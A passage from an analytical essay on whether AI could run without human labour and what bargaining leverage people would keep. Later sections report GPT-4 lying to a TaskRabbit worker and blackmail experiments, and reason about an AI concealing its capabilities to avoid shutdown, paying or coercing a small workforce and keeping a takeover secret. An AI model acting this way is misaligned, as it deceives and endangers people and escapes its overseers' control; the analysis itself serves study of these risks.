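The last two columns needn't add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost all their machines. Without farmers, the tractors would stand still and yields would fall by 100%, so farm machinery hasn't reached adequacy. Chess computers have reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow them down.

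She applies the milestones to AI research and the AI production stack. She thinks that if people stopped doing AI research today, AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't be totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy. She expects them to reach it within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow once there were enough robots and other machines for the AI to operate.

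Adequacy in production isn't quite enough for self-sufficiency. If a machine economy lost 11% of its GPUs a year, as the Llama 3 failures suggest it might, and could replace only 5%, it would be adequate by Cotra's definition but would still shrink until it collapsed. Adequacy would also be hard to detect, because no company would hand over a factory to machines that could only just run it.

Cotra is also interested in a weaker milestone, in which AI systems still need some people but not experts. She asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, if people put up with it, but that it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if there were also millions of robots.

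### Robot brains or robot bodies

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, in which case better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, so it would still need years of engineering even with better AI.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) supports Cotra with the example of remote-controlled machines. Operators have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used other machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. When a person supplies the intelligence, a fairly simple body can do skilled work. But people chose these jobs because the machines could do them. A surgical robot couldn't crawl under a building to connect a cable,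 no matter who controlled it. There was also usually someone nearby to set up and repair the machines.

The software that controls robots is improving. Binder reports that systems trained on recordings of people operating robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also control robot arms and fly drones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, mentions that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Cotra was encouraged by Google DeepMind's videos of robots that cope with slight changes in their surroundings, and says she would expect self-sufficient AI later if this kind of work stagnated.

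Folding laundry is a good test for robots because a towel can crumple in too many ways for anyone to program a movement for each. It is also a forgiving task, since a towel doesn't break if the robot grips it a little too hard, and a fold can be a centimetre out. A technician replacing a part in a chip-making machine has much less room for error.

### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that their makers are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known makers, planned to train robots on videos of people doing tasks. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel.

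A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled and took four times as long, even though she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

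He also doubts that more data will solve the problem as it did for speech, images and language, because engineers in those fields already had good ways of recording what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has yet developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

Several readers disagreed. One, who researches robot hands, was more impressed that the woman, who had relied on touch all her life, needed only about 20 seconds to find another way to light the match. He added that soft, flexible robot hands can already manipulate objects quite robustly without sensing anything, although he agreed that touch would matter in the end. Another pointed out that machines had mastered language from text alone, which sceptics once thought impossible.

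Binder's more practical counterexample is that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. The wearers feel some force through the cable and harness, and they have human brains, but their hooks are much simpler than a human hand. Machines could also change the work to suit their hands. Lee suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs.

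Brooks's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a humanoid could walk into any workplace and take over a person's job without changes. Humanoid makers promise this, but self-sufficient AI doesn't require it. Brooks expects plenty of robots in fifteen years, and he expects people to still call them humanoids even though many will have wheels, grippers or three arms. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

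Cotra's date still looks early compared with his forecast. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which would put it after September 2035. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the gap a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, so Huang isn't neutral either.

Walking robots can also injure people. A humanoid uses powerful motors to keep its balance, and if it falls, its metal legs can hit somebody hard. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. The danger wouldn't exist in a world without people, but machines would first have to spend years learning jobs, either around people or behind barriers.

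### What happens if robots keep breaking

Lee thinks people underestimate how hard it is to make robots last. A human body can work for decades and heal when cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days.

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year. If the robots never break, the number in service after *n* years is

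10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which passes ten million in year 10. Now suppose each robot lasts only a week and nobody can repair it. The number in service at any time is then one week's output. In year 17, this is

10,000 × 2¹⁶ / 52 ≈ 12.6 million

The table assumes that output always doubles, every robot starts work at once, and all of them last equally long.

| How long each robot lasts | Year in which ten million are in service | Robots made that year |
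|---|---|---|
| Never breaks | 10 | 5 million |
| One year | 11 | 10 million |
| One month | 15 | 164 million |
| One week | 17 | 655 million |

Poor durability would delay the result by only seven years if output kept doubling until it reached 655 million robots a year. That is about seven times the number of cars and trucks the world makes, and nobody would pay for robots that last only a week. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke after one week, it would have earned about $5,000 and lost its owner $25,000. Output would therefore stop doubling long before year 17, and one-week robots would probably never reach ten million.

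This supports Lee's view that repair costs matter as much as the number of robots. It also shows that a modest improvement in reliability would bring most of the benefit. In the table, robots that run for a year between breakdowns instead of a week save six years, and robots that never break save only one more.

### How many humanoids people are making

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 64,000 in 2026, and the total would pass ten million in 2030. But Denain and Rivière think this trend is probably anomalous. It started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. For the same reason, sales figures don't show how well the robots would hold up to years of daily shifts.

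They consider four-legged robots a better guide, because companies already use them for inspection and security. Production reached about 81,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every ten months. Production of industrial robot arms, which have been useful for decades, had been doubling about every eight years.

Prices are already low enough to attract buyers if the robots become useful. Binder puts the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, at around $13,500, and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. A cheap robot could still be expensive to run, though, if it often needs repairs.

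The supply of parts would limit how fast production could grow. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. If each robot lasted a week, fewer than 10,000 would be working at once.

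Giving robots better hands would make the shortage worse. The current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that if much of the industry copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more. Companies may therefore have to choose between building many clumsy robots and building fewer dexterous ones, at least at first.

They also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and more than two years in most Western countries. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them. Their estimate assumes that ordinary people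 manage everything and leaves out robots that build robots.

Lee's estimate is close to this growth rate. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. In the example above, robots that never broke would pass 100 million in year 14 and a billion in year 17. Lee and Cotra disagree more about whether this growth has begun. Cotra counts today's humanoids as the beginning of a trend, whereas Lee first wants to see a robot with most of the abilities and durability of a human body.

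### Know-how in chip factories and data centres

Even good robots would need to know what to do. Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan each know specific things about chip-making, such as which settings prevent a certain fault in a certain machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so an AI couldn't learn it even by reading every textbook.

Cotra suggests two ways AI could learn these jobs. Companies could train it while the experts are still doing the work, and they would have good reason to, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC's output. Alternatively, AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the jobs badly at first and improve by trial and error.

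Lee isn't sure automation would bring the factories much profit. He thinks people are there mainly to fix the machines, so replacing the workers would save salaries but might not produce many more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that America has too few trained workers to expand chip-making, so automation might allow companies to build factories they couldn't otherwise staff. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but thought the main obstacle might be the know-how itself.

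Learning to make chips by trial and error would be slow, because a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory. An AI could simulate some experiments and measure wafers partway through, but some faults would show up only in the finished chip. The AI could learn this way while people kept everything else running, but if people had just died, its existing chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

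Data centres are probably easier to automate. Meta's software can already find the faulty server in most cases. A data centre holds thousands of nearly identical servers in rows, so swapping them is repetitive work, and a company could design both the robot and the building for it. But that robot might still be unable to deal with a burst pipe.

### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and to hire people for the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the parts. The company then makes more of the product and may not need to automate the final step. Self-driving cars show how hard the last cases can be. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

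Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do most of the remaining jobs. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods, but language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at about the same time, because companies trained them on a very wide range of text. She expects something similar with physical work. The comparison is less convincing if Brooks is right that there is no record of touch equivalent to that text.

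This disagreement matters less for economic growth than for whether machines could keep running without people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to that task. If people had to do only one task in 100, it could grow 100-fold. But if the remaining task was repairing power lines and everyone died, production would eventually fall to zero in either case. An economy could therefore be almost fully automated and grow very fast while its machines still depended on people.

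Lee therefore sees humanoids as an early warning. If companies make great progress with specialised robots but sell few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If humanoids replace workers in more and more jobs, he thinks automation could reach 100% after about a decade. Cotra would also count specialised robots as progress if they kept taking over more of the work that AI depends on.

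Cotra adds that very intelligent systems might find a radically different technology that does the work without ordinary robots. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

### What a lunar factory would have to make for itself

Engineers considered a similar problem long before modern AI. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a ten-week NASA summer study held in 1980. One group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Freitas (1981) describes growing the factory from a 100-ton "seed" that would include robots for mining, paving and assembly.

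The main difficulty is getting a factory system to make all of its own materials, parts and tools. The share it can make is called closure, and a system with 100% closure can copy itself forever. *Are self replicating machines feasible* extends the requirement to energy and information, so the factory also has to power itself and hold all the instructions for making its parts.

If the lunar factory had 99% closure by weight, each 100-ton copy would need one ton of parts from Earth. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024 and require 1,023 tons from Earth. If Earth could send only 10 tons a year, the Moon could gain no more than ten factories a year, so growth would stop being exponential. If the deliveries ended, the existing factories would run until they needed a part they couldn't make.

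Weight is a misleading measure of closure, because the lightest parts can be the hardest to make. A factory that made everything except computer chips might have well over 99% closure by weight. That would work well for a Moon base, since rockets can easily carry chips, but it would be useless to an AI with nobody to send it chips.

The study's team argued that closure was plausible but didn't prove it. A rigorous proof would have required a list of every part, down to the screws and washers, and a way to make each one. NASA's summary of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as remotely controlled, so the plan still had a role for people on Earth.

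The world economy already makes all its own parts, since it imports nothing from other planets, but it cannot do so without human labour. Cotra wants a map of every step in AI production, which would be much like the parts list needed for the lunar study, except that it would list the jobs people do.

### How fast robots could build robots

If machines could do every job involved in making more machines, their number could grow very fast. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they present as a rough research note. They wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

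One proposed path has three stages. First, AI directs human workers, using cameras and microphones to advise each one. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, machines might work at a very small scale and copy themselves much faster, though nobody yet knows how to build such machines.

They estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. One uses American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper misprints these as billions). If all that value went into new factories and machines, it would take

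5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much equipment as there already was. If each new machine started work at once and helped to make the next, the time would fall to about 1.4 years, though replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it again. Davidson and Hadshar expect very capable AI to make factories two to four times as fast, so they settle on a year or less.

Their other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn this back in five months. They lengthen the estimate to one or two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.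 However, they then say that early doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", which is longer than their one-year estimate.

They also expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. They extend this trend until there are a billion times as many humanoids as today. The number of robots then doubles every few days on their most cautious assumptions, and in less than a second on their boldest. No factory could copy itself that fast, so the faster result mostly shows that such trends can't continue over so large a range.

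Binder's more detailed estimate uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one owns. From these he calculates that an economy that needed no human labour and put all its output into expanding could double its output about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would take longer, but still well under two years. If people took half the output for themselves, it would double every 20 months. Natural resources slow growth in his model but don't stop it, because mining makes up only about 1% of output.

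Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the estimates aren't fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method. Both also assume that AI can do all the work. The tables record how much steel a car factory buys but not what its workers know, so they can't help decide whether Cotra or Lee is right about hands, repairs and know-how. They do suggest that if those problems were solved, a shortage of machines wouldn't delay AI's takeover of the work for very long.

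Even then, the change would take years. Binder also modelled an economy that starts with today's factories. In that model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

During that time, people might be in greater demand than ever. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed workers could produce about ten times as much as workers do now, partly because many office workers would switch to manual jobs. Binder likewise thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom, because goods would be scarce and making them would pay well. Machines could therefore appear most dependent on people in the last few years before that dependence ended.

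## Whether being needed gives people power

Whether people could use the demand for their work to protect themselves depends on what would happen if they refused to do it. Sociologists and economists have studied the same problem between friends, between workers and employers, and between rival countries.

### Emerson's theory of power

Sociologists used to rank the people of a town by how powerful they were. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected that power belongs to a relationship, since the same person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

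power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends on A more when B strongly wants something A controls, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. For example, a builder who needs a loan depends heavily on the only bank in town, but much less once a second bank opens.

People's power over machines would therefore equal the machines' dependence on people, and the machines' power over people would equal people's dependence on machines. Both sides can have a lot of power at once. Emerson argued that equal dependence doesn't cancel out, because each side can still make the other do a great deal.

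Being hard to replace may give people more power than doing important work. Emerson thought a baseball team values its pitcher more than its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, not because pitching matters more. AI depends on farmers as well as chip engineers, because technicians have to eat, but a farmer would be much easier to replace than a chip engineer.

When one side depends more on the other, the stronger side tends to use its advantage, and the weaker side looks for relief. Suppose two children, A and B, have only each other to play with. Then C moves in and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less and starts to get his way more often. Emerson identified four changes that would restore the balance.

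| Change | Between the children | Between people and machines, if people are the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker side wants less | B loses interest in playing | People give up some of what machines provide |
| The weaker side finds alternatives | B makes other friends | People keep the skills and equipment to manage without machines |
| The stronger side wants more | B flatters A, who comes to value the friendship | Developers build machines that value people's approval |
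| The stronger side loses its alternatives | B and C insist on dealing with A together | Workers act as one, or governments restrict robots that could replace them |

He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Someone who learned to enjoy taking orders from an AI system would feel better but be just as exposed to its next demand.

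The theory explains what each side has reason to do but doesn't predict who will succeed. An AI system that replaced its repair crews with robots would be using the second method itself.

### Splitting what both sides produce

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out how two bargainers might divide what they produce together. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants. Each has an outside option, which is what they can get if they make no deal. Nash proved that, under a few further conditions, they will choose the deal that gives the largest number when their gains over these outside options are multiplied together. If they are dividing money, and each extra pound is worth about as much to them as the last, both gain equally.

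Suppose people and machines together produce 100. People alone could get 20, and machines alone nothing. If people receive *x*, the product of the two gains is

(*x* − 20) × (100 − *x*)

which is largest when *x* = 60. People get 60 and machines get 40, so each side is 40 better off than without a deal. More generally, if people alone could get *p* and machines alone could get *m*, people receive

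(100 + *p* − *m*) / 2

as long as *p* and *m* add up to less than 100.

| Without a deal, people get | Without a deal, machines get | Gain to split | People receive | Machines receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 0, because machines take the resources they fall back on | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

In the second row, people work as well as before and total output is the same. They lose more than half their income only because machines have become better at working without them.

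In the third row, people receive half of what they could once have produced alone. They would still accept, because refusing would leave them with nothing. Nash's original theory excluded this case by assuming that neither side could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the sides can threaten each other.

People could use threats too. A credible threat of damage that would reduce the machines' outside option in the third row from 80 to 30 would raise people's share from 10 to 35, even if they never carried it out. But the machines would have to believe that people would do it, and the damage might hurt people as well.

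### Strikes and patience

The table is only a rough guide to a real dispute. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) models bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers. In this model, a threat to leave for good is empty if the bargainer would do better by staying. The outcome depends instead on what each side receives while the dispute lasts, such as strike pay for the workers and sales from stock for the employer.

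If neither people nor machines got anything during a dispute, and both were equally patient, they would split the 100 evenly in the first row of the table, because neither could do better by leaving. In the second row, the machines could get 70 by leaving, so people would have to offer them 70 and keep 30. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this approach on real bargainers and found that it predicted their deals well compared with the usual method. The table's figures are a better fit for disputes in which both sides can carry on separately. Under either method, people receive much less once machines can produce most of the output alone.

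Patience also matters, because when offers follow one another quickly, the side that loses less from delay gets the larger share. If people's losses from waiting grew nine times as fast as the machines', people would get a tenth of what the two sides were dividing.

At present, people would have the advantage in a dispute with AI alone, because data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks if grid workers stopped working. But if machines had robots to run the power stations and also controlled people's food supply, they could probably hold out much longer than people could. A saved copy of a model doesn't need food, though something would still have to switch it back on.

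### Workers who can replace one another

So far the example has treated humanity as one bargainer, but people usually look for work separately. Suppose an AI system needs one technician, and two equally good ones want the job. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the pay is barely better than going without the job. Mohseni proves more generally that if an AI system can buy something from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only what it would have got without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell.

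Workers can gain bargaining power by acting together. Suppose machines produce 100 units with two repair crews, 90 with either crew alone and nothing with neither. If each crew bargains separately and gets half of what the machines would lose without it, each gets 5 units. A union of both crews could stop all production, so it would get 50 units, or 25 for each crew.

The result reverses when the crews do different jobs and the machines need both. Suppose one crew runs the power station and the other makes chips, so either crew can stop everything by itself. If each bargains separately and takes the other's pay as settled, each gets about 33. If they bargain together, they again get only 50 in total, or 25 each.

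Horn and Wolinsky's *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988) found the same pattern in a more detailed model. In it, groups of workers that can replace each other form a joint union, while groups that do complementary work organise separately.

Data-centre technicians in Texas and Frankfurt are in the first situation, because an AI system can move its work from one place to the other. They would gain from a worldwide union, but any country that stayed out could attract the data centres. Engineers who make the most advanced lithography machines are closer to the second situation. They might do very well on their own and have little reason to share their gains with the rest of humanity.

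The same problem affects governments that want to control AI by controlling chips. Mohseni accepts that controlling chips would give somebody leverage over AI, but points out that this leverage would belong to whoever had the chips. Everybody else would depend on how that group treated them.

### Mohseni's model of mutual need

Mohseni asks when a deal with AI would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI existed. This is a stricter test than whether people would accept the deal. In the third row of the table, people accept 10, although they could once have produced 20 alone.

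In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people get too little to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI produces only a fraction *θ* of what it otherwise could. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 (it can do nothing without people) to 1 (it doesn't need them). People must receive a share *h* to be as well off as before, and *h* shrinks as AI makes resources more useful to them. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people need only a quarter of the resources if AI makes those resources four times as productive.

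An AI that doesn't care about people gains a fraction 1 − *θ* of its output from their cooperation, so it will give up at most that fraction of the resources. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

*θ* < 1 − *h*

If *h* is a quarter, the AI must be less than 75% independent. This condition doesn't include the AI's capability, so a very capable AI could still trade with people to everyone's benefit if it depended on them, and a less capable one might not if it could manage alone.

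An AI could depend completely on people and still leave them poorer than they were before AI. If it had nearly all the bargaining power, it would pay people just enough to keep them working, unless they could get more by refusing. Suppose this payment took a tenth of the resources. With resources four times as productive as before, the formula puts people's welfare at about half its level before AI. They would accept this if refusing would leave them even worse off.

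The second source of leverage is the harm people could do to the AI if bargaining failed. If *γ* is the share of its potential output that the AI would lose in a conflict, an AI that doesn't care about people might still leave them as well off as before, but only if

*h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

If the AI is fully independent and *h* is a quarter, people would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. This becomes harder as the AI grows. Being able to destroy 30 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100, but a minor one to an AI that produces 1,000.

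Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. In the model, the AI gives a weight *α* to people's welfare and 1 − *α* to its own goal. If *κ* is the amount of its goal that the AI achieves with each unit of resources, then for a fully independent AI

*α* ≥ *κh* / (*κh* + 0.63)

where 0.63 is people's welfare before AI. If *h* is a quarter and *κ* is 1, the AI must give people's welfare a weight of at least 28%. If *κ* is 10, this rises to 80%, and if *κ* is 100, to 98%. The exact percentages depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the direction doesn't. The more an AI could do with people's share, the more it has to care about them to leave it alone.

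### Where the model is weakest

The conclusion that people would need an almost perfectly aligned AI depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, the assumption that as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people. Mohseni admits this could be false. For example, an AI built to look after one library might have no use for another million computers.

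The premise can also fail if people need less and less. Suppose AI becomes ten times as capable but also makes resources ten times as productive for people. Then *κ* is ten times as large and *h* is a tenth as large, so the minimum weight on people's welfare doesn't change. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far.

The claim that trade stops protecting people once AI no longer needs them depends on AI becoming independent, which the model assumes without proof. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that might happen. The claim doesn't require AI to have insatiable goals, but people might lose nothing when trade ended if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they had.

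The model represents time more realistically than a model of a single bargain would. People might agree to good terms with an AI today, but the AI could demand new terms once it no longer needed people. If people expected this, they would have a reason to halt development, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. A binding promise would solve the problem, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

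An AI that expected people to halt any very capable system would have a reason to hide how capable it was. Even a well-meaning AI would have this reason if it valued continuing to run. People might therefore not notice that they were losing leverage.

Finally, Mohseni considers many competing AI systems. A system that leaves people a quarter of its resources grows more slowly than one that keeps everything. To prevent systems that keep everything from spreading, monitors would have to take away at least a quarter of their resources on average, for example by catching them half the time and confiscating half of what they had. This assumes that systems with more resources spread faster, which may not be true if customers and developers choose which systems to copy.

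### Enslaved workers, miners, dockers and horses

People can be needed and still have little power, as American slavery shows. In 1860, slaveholders held nearly four million people and depended heavily on their labor. Cotton, most of it grown by enslaved workers, made up more than half of the country's exports. Yet slaveholders could whip the people they enslaved, sell their children or kill them. Several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and federal law required free states to return those who escaped.

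Emerson's theory can explain why slaveholders had power over workers they needed if safety from violence counts as something the slaveholder controls. The enslaved workers then depended on the slaveholders even more than the slaveholders depended on them. But being needed is then much less reassuring, because a party willing to use force can create dependence whenever it likes.

During the Civil War, the Union army's lines gave enslaved people somewhere to go. Roughly half a million reached them, and nearly 180,000 Black men served in that army. The historian W. E. B. Du Bois later called the mass withdrawal of labour from the plantations a general strike. Plantations had always needed these workers, but withholding work became far more effective once an army could protect those who left.

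British coal strikes show how much substitutes matter. Coal supplied most of the country's electricity when miners went on strike in January 1972. Pickets stopped fuel from reaching power stations, the government rationed electricity, and after seven weeks the miners won a large pay rise. Another strike in 1974 led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, and the result forced him from office.

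Coal still supplied most of Britain's electricity when miners went on strike again in 1984. This time the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, which also burned more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The country still needed coal, but it could hold out longer than the miners, so there were no power cuts and the strike collapsed after a year.

Dockers' skills were less scarce than miners'. In 1889, London employers hired dockers by the hour from crowds at the dock gates, so they could easily replace anyone who complained. That August the dockers went on strike together, and skilled stevedores joined them. After about five weeks they won most of what they wanted, including a minimum of sixpence an hour.

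Later dockers used their bargaining power to protect themselves before machines could weaken it. In 1960 the union on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in return for pensions and guaranteed pay, while it could still close the ports. In October 2024 dockers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. Their new contract also limited automation. People might want to make similar deals with the owners of AI before machines can do their work. But the dockers could enforce their contracts in courts that the port owners had to obey.

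People need livestock, but livestock have no power. People keep more than a billion cattle, but a cow can't withhold milk to get better terms or organise the herd. The farmer decides what it eats, when it breeds and when it dies. Mohseni notes that domesticated animals survive on the stronger partner's terms, and that most American horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Their number fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

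People can organise, which makes them more like dockers than cattle. But they would lose much of this advantage if machines controlled how they communicated. If machines kept people only as insurance against a disaster, people would be in a weaker position than dockers even if they could organise, because on an ordinary day they would have no work to withhold.

### Getting people's work without giving them power

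An AI system that needed people's work could pay for it with money it earned through computer work or stole. Most workers have little say in what their employer does with their work, and many have never met the owners. Good pay might make people richer without giving them any control over the AI, and wages couldn't stay above the cost of having a machine do the same job.

AI systems have already used human workers in a few small cases. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model, in a safety test, had asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had given the model a good deal of help, but it came up with the lie itself.

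In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, with staff from the company Andon Labs restocking the shelves when the model sent a request. In early 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for errands and other physical tasks. In both cases people had set up the agents and usually provided the money. These examples show that an AI system can give people work through ordinary channels, but not that it could build a loyal workforce.

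The model in the TaskRabbit case gave a false reason for a harmless request. A system with a larger plan could hide the purpose of the work from most of its workers, as the managers of the atomic bomb project did. This would work best for short, simple jobs. Someone who spent years running a power station for a secret employer would have far more time to become suspicious.

Persuasion could make people willing to help even when they knew whom they were helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, then rated it again. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinions compared with a chat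 about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Many later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. By a slightly different estimate, this narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1.

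AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at noticing which ones were false.

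In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21p, while talking to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7p. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving an extra 21p is much easier than working against one's own interests.

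When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

This supports Lee's doubt that an AI could win over accomplices who would keep its secrets for months. But an AI that employed people could talk to them every day, and some jobs take only an afternoon. The study tested only text, so it doesn't contradict Lee's view that people find in-person conversations more persuasive.

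An AI system could also threaten people, as several models did in the blackmail experiments. But a threat needs something to back it up, such as a secret, control of somebody's bank account or a weapon, and the victim may go to the police. The system would therefore do better to pay most people and threaten only those it couldn't replace.

### Why a small workforce could be easier to control

Cotra worries that an AI needing only a few thousand people could coerce or recruit enough of them to keep itself running while it took control. If one person in a million would willingly help an AI take over, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, enough to fill a few thousand jobs if the AI could find them and tell them what to do. To fill ten million jobs with volunteers, it would need about one person in 800. An AI that could direct unskilled workers through earpieces could use almost any of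 the 8,000, but one that needed experienced lithography engineers might find none among them.

A plan is also easier to keep secret when fewer people help with it. Suppose each helper has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one helper exposes it in a year is about 10% with 100 helpers, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. An AI that already ruled openly wouldn't need secrecy, but it would still have to watch its workers for sabotage.

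American slavery shows that a large workforce can be coerced. But slaveholders relied on overseers, patrols, courts and soldiers to control four million people, and nearly all these enforcers were human. An AI coercing millions of people would also need enforcers. It could pay some people to control the rest, or it could use surveillance and robots, and might then need few human enforcers.

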